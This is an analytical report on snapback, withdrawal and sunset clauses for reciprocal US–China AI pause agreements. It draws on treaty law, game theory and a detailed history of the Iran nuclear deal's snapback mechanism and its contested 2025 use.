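# Snapback, withdrawal and sunset clauses in reciprocal AI pause agreements

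## What a reciprocal AI pause is and how it can end

A reciprocal AI pause is an agreement in which each party limits its development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems only for as long as the other named parties do the same. The parties can be states or companies, and the limit can be a full stop or a cap. A pause that one country imposes on itself has no such condition. In November 2026, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", the American broadcaster VOA reported. Congress can do that alone, and such a statute would bind American laboratories whatever China did. In a reciprocal pause, each party restrains itself in exchange for the others' restraint, so the agreement has to settle what happens when one party stops complying.

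No reciprocal AI pause was in force in early December 2026, but researchers have drafted agreements for one. Diplomats have written exit clauses into nuclear weapons treaties for more than half a century.

Most of the drafts start from a case like this one. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each promise to stop anyone on their territory from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. Training means adjusting a model on data, and engineers measure the computation it takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Computation is convenient to cap because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. Each country's cap holds only as long as the other's does.

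*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft agreement for this case, including an article on withdrawal. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone building AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to do it safely. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. By the paper's figures, the limit is lower than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could go on using existing models.

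A compute cap does not completely stop progress, because developers also improve their algorithms and data. Finke (2026) makes this point in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which assumes a cap signed by China and the NATO states. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on some kinds of AI research. "Pause" is a loose word in this literature, since a party can comply with a cap while its models keep improving.

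Other proposals differ in who signs and what triggers the limit. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap on training compute. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional treaty under which auditors would examine models above a compute threshold and could halt development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for companies in 2023. If tests find a dangerous capability in one developer's model, that developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who then pause too.

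### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year they agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons (War on the Rocks, 2026). In May 2026, the month of a summit in Beijing, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). At a second summit, in Washington in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and to a channel for alerting each other to incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents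 the channel would cover.

Neither arrangement limits what anyone may develop. According to War on the Rocks, both lack verification and enforcement and belong with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. That category seems right. An incident channel might help a later pause by giving a government that suspects cheating a way to ask about it, but a government can use the channel while still racing to develop AI.

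Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of it in the written statements from the meeting, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. In the Chinese account, from the Xinhua news agency via Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

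As of 4 December, the latest step in the talks was Trump's announcement to reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Other signs point away from a cap. That week, Trump said the United States opposed anything to "control or stifle" the technology, and Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent insisted that the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

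### Four reasons for a pause to end

Finke describes two ways an agreement can end. Either the agreement has achieved its purpose, or a party wants to leave before it has. Parties can want to leave for different reasons, and treaty drafters have developed different clauses for each, so it helps to split the second case into three.

| Why the pause ends | Clause that provides for it | How the clause works | Who judges |
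|---|---|---|---|
| A party cheats | Snapback | An earlier state of affairs returns automatically after an alleged breach, unless a decision stops it | The party that complains |
| An outsider catches up | Supreme-interests withdrawal | A party may leave, on notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | The party that leaves |
| A party changes its mind | Ordinary withdrawal, or a sunset clause | A party leaves after a notice period, or declines to renew when a fixed term runs out | The party that leaves |
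| The pause has done its work | Relaxation condition | An agreed finding or event loosens or ends the limits | Whoever the agreement names, such as an expert panel |

A notice period is the time between announcing a withdrawal and being free of the obligations. It gives the remaining parties a chance to persuade the withdrawing party to stay, or to prepare for its departure. Snapback could mean two things in an AI pause, because the "earlier state of affairs" could be penalties on the party that cheated or the other parties' freedom to develop AI. This report calls the return of that freedom "release" to distinguish it from the return of penalties.

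In practice, the reasons for ending a pause overlap. If American intelligence agencies suspected a secret Chinese training run but could not prove it, Washington could allege a breach and start a snapback, or it could declare its supreme interests in danger without mentioning cheating. A government that had lost enthusiasm for the pause could make the same declaration, since under a supreme-interests clause nobody else gets to check the claim. Drafters who want a pause to survive a change of government in one country therefore cannot rely only on how the agreement words those reasons.

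An outsider can end a pause even when both parties fully comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely within a couple of years. These are rough guesses made in 2025, and the second depends on an assumption about how fast countries well behind the frontier can advance. Still, it is hard to dispute that a two-party pause leaves both parties exposed to developers outside it.

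### What each side gains by racing

Whether a reciprocal pause can last depends on what each party would gain by breaking it. In the table below, the United States and China each choose to pause or to race, and each outcome has invented scores for both countries, with higher scores being better. The first number in each cell is the American score.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
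| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same holds for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

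The condition in a reciprocal pause is meant to make cheating less attractive. Suppose the two sides expect to face this choice every quarter for ten quarters, and that if one side cheats, the other detects it after *k* quarters and both race from then on. Keeping the pause throughout brings each side 3 × 10 = 30. Cheating brings the cheater 5 for each of the first *k* quarters and 1 for each of the rest, or 10 + 4*k* in total. Cheating therefore brings more than pausing only if *k* is greater than 5, meaning that it stays hidden for more than half the period. Quick detection and a credible response can thus sustain the pause even between parties who would each prefer to race alone.

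This calculation favors the pause by giving a lead the same value in every quarter. But a lead in AI may compound, and a cheat who reached a decisive capability in the third quarter would have little reason to care what happened in the fourth. If leads do compound this way, inspectors have far less time than the calculation implies.

The game becomes an assurance game if racing while the other side pauses brings 2 instead of 5, because the racer would be building something it cannot control. The United States then does best by pausing if China pauses (3 against 2) and by racing if China races (1 against 0). Each side prefers the joint pause as long as the other keeps it, but fears being the only one to stop. With these numbers, a government that puts the chance of the other side pausing at *p* expects 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so pausing is better when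 *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* is high enough, because the expected payoff from racing is always 1 + *p* higher than from pausing.

In an assurance game, an exit clause should mainly reassure the parties, and an easy exit may help, since a party that knows it can leave in time has less to fear from joining. In a prisoner's dilemma, an easy exit also makes it easier for a party to get the payoff of 5 by defecting while the other keeps pausing.

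The evidence about which game the United States and China are in is mostly what leaders say, and it points both ways. Almost everyone agrees that pausing alone has a payoff of 0. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. The disagreement is over the payoff for racing alone. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted in War on the Rocks, implies a 5. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found a similar view in Washington. When she asked how large an American lead would make a slowdown acceptable, nobody had a clear answer, and her *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* interprets the policies as meaning the larger the better. A government that thinks this way never reaches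 a lead at which it would rather pause.

Scher and colleagues would put the payoff for racing alone far below 3, since they expect a superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, whoever builds it. They also report that Elon Musk has said he takes part in the race because he believes others would run it without him, which is how someone in an assurance game would reason. So which game a government is playing depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the technology itself is. Two governments may disagree about that, in which case one may be playing the first game while the other plays the second.

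### The rules when a treaty is silent on exit

If a US–China cap were a treaty with no terms for leaving, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general rulebook for treaties between states, would supply them. China joined the Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. However, the International Court of Justice held in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that the Convention's rules on breach and changed circumstances (Articles 60 to 62) in many respects restate customary law, which also binds states that never joined.

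**Leaving by right.** Under Article 54, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Where the treaty has no withdrawal provision, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A party that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. In a dispute over an AI pause, the state that wanted to leave could argue that arms-control treaties normally have a withdrawal clause, so the parties must have assumed a right to withdraw. The others could answer that the drafters knew about those clauses and chose not to include one. Twelve months is also a long time in AI, where Finke assumes an American lead over China of about seven months.

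**Leaving because of a breach.** Article 60 covers a material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. A secret training run far above the cap would surely qualify, but a late inventory of chips might not. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party may then terminate it or suspend it in whole or in part. If it has more, the other parties can end the treaty for everyone or expel the violator only if they all agree. A single state may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party. The International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention, had disarmament treaties in mind when it wrote that rule, and the rule would fit an AI pause well.

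Article 60 thus already provides a kind of reciprocity, but it is slow. Under Article 65, the injured party must notify the others of its intentions and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. The Convention has no quick way to determine whether the breach took place, and an accused state will usually deny it.

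**Leaving because circumstances have changed.** Article 62 allows a party to withdraw from or suspend the treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they have yet to perform. A state cannot use the article if its own breach caused the change. Finke suggests that a likely case for using it would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

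His example meets two of the conditions but may not meet the third. Researchers, including Finke, have been publishing on this danger for years, so a government would struggle to claim that nobody foresaw it. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that advances in environmental knowledge had changed the circumstances, and the Court replied that such developments were not completely unforeseen and that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. Progress in AI looks even easier to foresee. Negotiators who worry about outsiders would do better to write a clause covering them than to rely on Article 62.

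**What happens afterwards.** Under Article 70, the parties no longer have to perform a treaty once it ends, so the end of an AI pause agreement would release states from the pause. Legal situations that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before that date remain. For example, a state that had handed over chips for destruction would not be entitled to replacements just because the pause ended. When one state lawfully withdraws from a treaty with several parties, the treaty ends only between that state and the others. The remaining states still owe each other the pause unless they have agreed otherwise, though they might not want to continue it once a competitor is free to race.

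### Political commitments and company pledges

All of these rules apply only if the agreement is a treaty, which the Convention defines as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Governments often prefer a political commitment, which they sign or announce without intending it to be legally binding. A political commitment is faster to make, and in the United States it does not need a Senate vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and its negotiators wrote their own snapback into it.

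A state may drop a political commitment at any time, without giving twelve months' notice, getting anyone's consent, or showing that another state broke the rules or that circumstances changed. In 2023, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European transparency measures unrelated to the Vienna Convention. War on the Rocks uses the case to show how easily states abandon such arrangements. A state that suspects cheating can also stop complying at once, without proving a material breach.

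No court can force a nuclear power to keep its AI laboratories idle, and Finke assumes that even a signed agreement would bind the great powers through little more than the damage to their reputation if they broke it. On that assumption, the main benefit of a treaty is its procedure for leaving. A party that wants to leave lawfully has to tell the others, wait, and in some cases give its reasons, and the others can respond during the wait. The parties could include a notice period in a political commitment too, but a government that ignored it would be breaking its word, not the law.

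Companies are further from the Convention's protection because it covers only agreements between states. The nearest existing example is a pledge on the internal oversight of AI models, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. They met officials again on 3 December, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report in a Russian state outlet that quotes the White House. The companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor. None of the reported terms limits what they train, so this is not a pause. Amodei called in September for a slowdown across the industry, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but this doesn't commit any of them to slow down.

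If AI companies pledged to pause and one resumed training, its rivals would have a grievance but probably no legal claim. A court might enforce a contract between them, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. A government could also turn the pledge into domestic law. The companies could then no longer legally withdraw on their own, but the government could release them by repealing the statute, and it would not have to notify anyone abroad unless a treaty required it.

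## The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal

The best-known snapback clause is in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a weapon. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant.

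Some of the sanctions came from resolutions that the UN Security Council had passed against Iran between 2006 and 2010. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. This was a problem for the Western governments because, if the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new ones. The snapback clause avoided this by bringing the old sanctions back unless the Council voted to keep them off.

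### From complaint to sanctions

The deal was a political commitment, but the UN Security Council gave the snapback clause legal force by writing it into a binding resolution, *Resolution 2231* (2015), which includes the deal as an annex. Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal cover complaints between participants, and paragraphs 10 to 15 of the resolution cover how the Council handles a complaint that reaches it. The steps are as follows.

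1. A participant that believes the other side is not meeting its commitments takes the issue to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The Commission has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any participant that considers the issue unresolved can refer it to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Alongside the ministers' review, or in place of it, either side of the dispute can ask for an opinion from an Advisory Board. The board has three members, one from each side and one independent. It also has 15 days, and its opinion does not bind anyone.
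3. The Joint Commission has up to five more days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining participant is still not satisfied and considers the issue "significant non-performance", it can stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. The notification starts a 30-day clock. Any Council member can submit a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one and hold a vote before the 30 days run out.
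6. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Without extensions, the dispute stages take 35 days and the Council stage takes 30, so a complaint could bring the sanctions back in 65 days. The Commission and the ministers could extend their own stages, but only by consensus.

The Council votes on a draft to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto ends the relief. If France complains, it can veto the draft and bring the sanctions back even if all 14 other members want the relief to continue. A Russian or Chinese veto of the same draft would also bring the sanctions back. Paragraph 12 lets the Council "decide otherwise", but that would take another resolution, which France could also veto. Germany has no veto, so a German complaint would succeed only if a permanent member vetoed the draft or the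 draft won fewer than nine votes.

Under paragraph 11, a participant only had to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" to be significant non-performance, without having to prove it. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from the Advisory Board, but the sanctions would return whether or not it did so.

The drafters added some protections. If the complaining state told the Council within the 30 days that the parties had resolved the issue, the relief would continue, so the parties could use that time for a final round of bargaining. Returning sanctions would not apply to contracts companies had signed with Iran before the snapback, provided the work was consistent with the deal and the resolutions. Under paragraph 27, the deal's provisions set no precedent for any other state.

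Iran had much less to gain from the procedure. It could also take a complaint to the Joint Commission and, if the outcome did not satisfy it, stop observing its nuclear limits. Read literally, the resolution even allowed Iran to notify the Council, since paragraph 10 lists it among the participants, but a notification could only bring back sanctions on Iran itself. The procedure gave Iran no way to penalize the United States or a European country for breaking the deal.

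Iran had announced that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, and both the deal and the resolution record this. A government that triggered snapback over a modest violation would therefore risk losing the limits that Iran was still observing. This made the clause more useful as a threat than as a punishment when Iran was mostly complying.

### The American exit and the attempt of 2020

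President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions on Iran. He called the deal defective, but he did not take a complaint through the Joint Commission or notify the Security Council. He did not need the snapback clause to restore American sanctions, because a government can impose its own sanctions without anyone's consent. The UN sanctions remained lifted, and the other participants stayed in the deal.

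Iran complied at first but later resumed activities that the deal prohibited, according to Kelsey Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), written for the Arms Control Association. Iran began these steps in 2019 and said that paragraph 36 gave it the right to stop performing when others did not perform. France's ambassador told the Security Council in 2025 that Iran had simply chosen to stop implementing its commitments. China's ambassador replied that American pressure had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back its compliance", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The deal had no body that could settle this dispute with a binding ruling, so the steps that Iran called its remedy for the American exit became the European case for bringing the sanctions back.

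France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020. According to *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, a chart from the American monitoring project Iran Watch, the participants extended the discussion in the Joint Commission on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. The E3 did not go to the Security Council at that point.

In August 2020, more than two years after the United States left the deal, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. Only a participant could do this, so he relied on paragraph 10 of the resolution, which lists the United States among the "JCPOA participants". The Council had never amended that list, so in the American view the United States still had the right to give notice.

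Thirteen of the 15 Council members objected to the US notification, including France and the United Kingdom, arguing that the United States had given up its status as a participant in 2018. The Council's president took no further action on the notification, so the Council never voted on continuing the sanctions relief. When the 30 days ended in September, the United States declared the UN sanctions back in force, but other governments continued to treat them as lifted. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

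Under the resolution, the 30-day clock ran automatically once it had started. The American argument from paragraph 10 had some basis, since the resolution has no procedure for removing a participant from the list. It failed because the other governments, whose customs officers and banks would have to apply the sanctions, did not accept that a valid complaint existed. The resolution protected the clause against a veto but did not name anyone to decide whether a notification was valid.

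### The European notice of 2025

The E3 notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. Their letter listed a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, according to *Iran* (2025), a briefing by the independent organisation Security Council Report. The stockpile included several hundred kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, which inspectors could not account for after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. The letter also cited advanced centrifuges, enrichment at prohibited sites and Iran's cuts to international monitoring.

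The E3 used the threat of snapback to bargain. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, back into its facilities, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iranian and European diplomats met in Geneva on 25 August but did not agree on terms (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). Iran had just allowed inspectors back to the Bushehr power plant, which had not been bombed, but the Europeans wanted more.

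On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on arrangements for resuming inspections. They did not publish the text, and the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, so the E3 could not check before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later suggested that Iran and France had made progress on a framework for an extension but that France could not get American approval. France's ambassador told the Council that Iran had refused to make specific commitments. The 30-day window ended without a settlement.

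South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, submitted the draft resolution that the procedure required and put it to the vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief. Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft received four of the nine votes it needed.

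China and Russia then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The Council rejected the proposal on 26 September, with every member voting as it had a week earlier, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Several opponents said they wanted conditions attached. Slovenia, for example, argued that an extension meant to make room for diplomacy should have precisely defined conditions. The sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). That was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, so some accounts date the return to 28 September.

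The Europeans did not need their vetoes, because neither draft came close to the nine votes required to continue sanctions relief. The outcome still depended on the Council voting on whether to continue relief rather than whether to reimpose sanctions. Nine members voted against continuing it, enough to pass an ordinary sanctions resolution, but Russia or China would surely have vetoed one. Guyana and South Korea abstained to leave room for diplomacy, but their abstentions had the same effect as votes against.

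### Was the notification valid?

China, Iran and Russia rejected the European notification in a joint letter dated 2 September 2025. They argued that the E3 had lost the right to use the clause by siding with the United States after it left the deal and by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran. They also argued that the E3 had not exhausted the remedies in the deal before going to the Council. Russia's representative called the E3 "chronic violators" of the resolution. The British representative replied that the procedure required only that a participant notify the Council of an issue it believed to be significant non-performance.

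The text of the resolution supports the British reply. Paragraph 11 depends on whether the complaining state is a participant and on what it believes, and it does not require that state to have kept its own commitments. Unlike the United States, the E3 had never left the deal, so they could object to the American attempt in 2020 and use the clause later without contradicting themselves. The opposing view has support in general international law. In a 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship. But applying that principle here would make the clause nearly useless. After seven years of sanctions and counter-measures, every participant could point to some failure by the others, and nobody had the authority to decide which failures counted.

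The complaint that the E3 skipped remedies is harder to dismiss. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a state's notification is supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The E3 had opened that process in 2020, but the participants had left it in the Joint Commission with no end date, so it is debatable whether the E3 exhausted it. However, the binding text is the resolution, and its paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. The E3 therefore seem to have had a strong position in the Council, though a more cautious complainant would have restarted the dispute stages, which would have taken another 35 days.

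Iran, Russia and China have also argued since then that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions and the Council's role. Paragraph 8 provides for the resolution to terminate ten years after the deal came into effect, but paragraph 9 prevents this if snapback has already restored the old sanctions. The expiry argument therefore works only if the European notification was invalid, and it adds little to the other objections.

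No court has ruled on the snapback. After the vote of 26 September, Russia's representative told the Security Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Most other members treat the sanctions as legally binding.

### Sanctions without a working committee

In response to the return of the sanctions, Iran announced that it would suspend the Cairo arrangement with the IAEA, but President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the issue. A year later, on 27 October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors were still verifying material only at Bushehr, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026). Iran had not given them what they needed to verify its other declared material, including about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

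Snapback did not cause all of this. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after the bombing began and two months before the European notice. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, and the war that followed makes the effect of the sanctions on Iranian policy even harder to isolate. But after a year, the sanctions had not brought the inspectors back.

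The clearer lesson is that Council members can disagree about whether a snapback restores the bodies that enforce the sanctions. Under the old resolutions, the 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in 2006, oversaw the sanctions. It included all the Council's members. A panel of independent experts investigated violations. Most Council members hold that both bodies came back with the sanctions, but China and Russia recognise neither.

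Behnam Ben Taleblu, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, anticipated this problem in September 2025, when he told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether the United States and Europe could recreate the panel of experts. By that test, the snapback has failed so far, because almost every step in getting the two bodies working required a new decision that Russia and China could block.

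| Part of the old system | What it needed after the 30 days | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations on states, such as the arms embargo and asset freezes | Nothing | In force, according to most Council members; Iran, Russia and China disagree |
| Chair of the committee | Agreement among Council members | No chair |
| Committee reports and changes to the sanctions list | Consensus in the committee | None approved |
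| Members of the expert panel | Approval by the committee | Eight candidates, none approved |
| Renewal of the panel's mandate | A new resolution, open to a veto | Russia and China vetoed it |

The dispute over the committee also held up the allocation of chairs for all the Council's subsidiary bodies for 2026, because members divide up those posts together. When the United States presided over the Council in March, it took on the functions of committee chair and drafted the report that the committee must give the Council every 90 days. Colombia tried the same in June. China and Russia objected to both drafts, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), so the Council discussed the committee's work without a report. The committee also failed to approve an American update to the sanctions list and the UN Secretariat's eight candidates for the panel, apparently because China and Russia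 opposed them.

By June, the committee had received 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and had let them all through by not objecting. China and Russia wrote each time to say that they did not recognise the committee, but they did not stop the requests. The committee probably managed this because exemptions, unlike its other tasks, went through unless a member objected.

Russia also challenged the meetings themselves, arguing that the item had left the Council's agenda when resolution 2231 expired. In March the Council voted 11 to 2 to go ahead, with China and Russia against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The United Nations reported the same count in June, and the Council voted to go ahead once more before Grossi's briefing in October. China and Russia could not veto the meetings because the votes were procedural.

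China and Russia do have a veto over a panel's mandate. Unlike the committee, the panel had a fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explained. That term was due to end on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States proposed extending it by a year. On 17 September, 11 members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The same count had been enough to hold a meeting, but this time the two votes against were vetoes, so the extension failed. The panel had never started work because none of its proposed members had been approved, as AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) confirmed.

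Snapback could restore the sanctions by default because legal obligations can exist without further action. Enforcing them also required a chair for the sanctions committee and experts for its panel, and under the old resolutions the Council's members had to agree on both. Resolution 2231 let a permanent member use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but permanent members could still veto the decisions needed to make them work.

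The drafters could have gone further by letting the UN Secretary-General appoint the experts unless the Council voted against them. Paragraph 16 of the same resolution set a similar rule for requests by states to supply Iran with certain nuclear goods. The Joint Commission's recommendation on each request counted as approved unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. Russia and China might have refused to accept such a rule for the experts in 2015. Even if they had agreed, they could still have declined to cooperate with the experts, but they could not have kept the panel empty.

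The importance of the missing panel is disputed. The British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said after the veto that the sanctions remained "fully in force" and binding on every UN member, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, argued that the Council had lost its main source of impartial reporting on violations. Both can be right, since a government that accepts the sanctions can enforce them without a panel. The European Union restored its matching sanctions within days of the snapback in 2025. A panel matters most for exposing states that do not enforce the sanctions, and MacIntosh accused Russia of helping Iran evade them.

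The legal disagreement has not narrowed. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) says that on 2 December 2026 Iran's UN mission objected to a new report by the Secretary-General on the implementation of resolution 2231, arguing that he had no mandate to write it because the resolution no longer existed. Whether the UN sanctions apply to a bank or shipping company now depends largely on which government it answers to.

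## Whether a snapback could work in an AI pause

In an AI pause, a snapback could restore penalties on the party that cheated, release the other parties from their commitments, or do both. Suppose that a year into a US–China pause, inspectors discover that China has been secretly training a model far above the cap for the past six months. The United States could just as easily be the one that cheated, and that would change the answer in a few places.

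### Penalties on the violator

Chips are the obvious thing to withhold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share around the world, but a chip is a physical object that a supplier can refuse to sell. Some proposals therefore make access to chips the reward for compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar a state from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar plan, which depends on the United States and its allies being able to keep chips and data centres from states that do not comply.

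A ban on chip sales could slow China's later training runs, but it would not undo a secret run on chips China already had. A snapback can also only restore penalties that the parties have lifted, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If the pause left those restrictions in place, China would have no chip imports to lose by cheating. If the United States lifted them, China would receive chips that a later ban could not take back, which would leave it better equipped to cheat. Letting China rent computing time in foreign data centres instead would avoid some of this problem, because the owners could cut off its access.

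China has also had years to prepare for a chip ban. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington tightening controls meant to block such hardware. This suggests that a new ban would hurt less than the first one did, though one phone chip does not prove that China can make enough AI chips for frontier training.

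Iran faced several larger economies that could penalise it together, and it could do little in return, whereas the main parties to an AI pause would be restraining each other. If the United States cheated, China could not cut off its chip supply, because American companies design most of the chips and American allies make them. China could restrict exports of rare-earth minerals, as it did in 2025, but that would be a general trade penalty with little direct effect on a training run. Other countries would have to decide whether to penalise one of the two largest economies.

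Putting the clause in a Security Council resolution would not solve this. Both countries have a veto, so if the Council had to vote to keep the penalties off, either could reimpose them on the other. The accused country could then veto a panel of experts to monitor them, as Russia and China did over Iran, but in this case to protect itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, is more broadly sceptical, accusing China of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to stop its partners enforcing them. Its evidence comes from trade, where the stakes are lower, and China would surely make the same complaint about the United States. Either way, the penalties would bind a great power only as far as it accepted them, so they seem better suited to smaller parties that depend on imported chips.

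### Release of the other parties

Releasing a country from the pause requires much less cooperation than reimposing sanctions. If China cheats, the United States can start training again without a sanctions committee or the help of any third country, but doing so in time is difficult.

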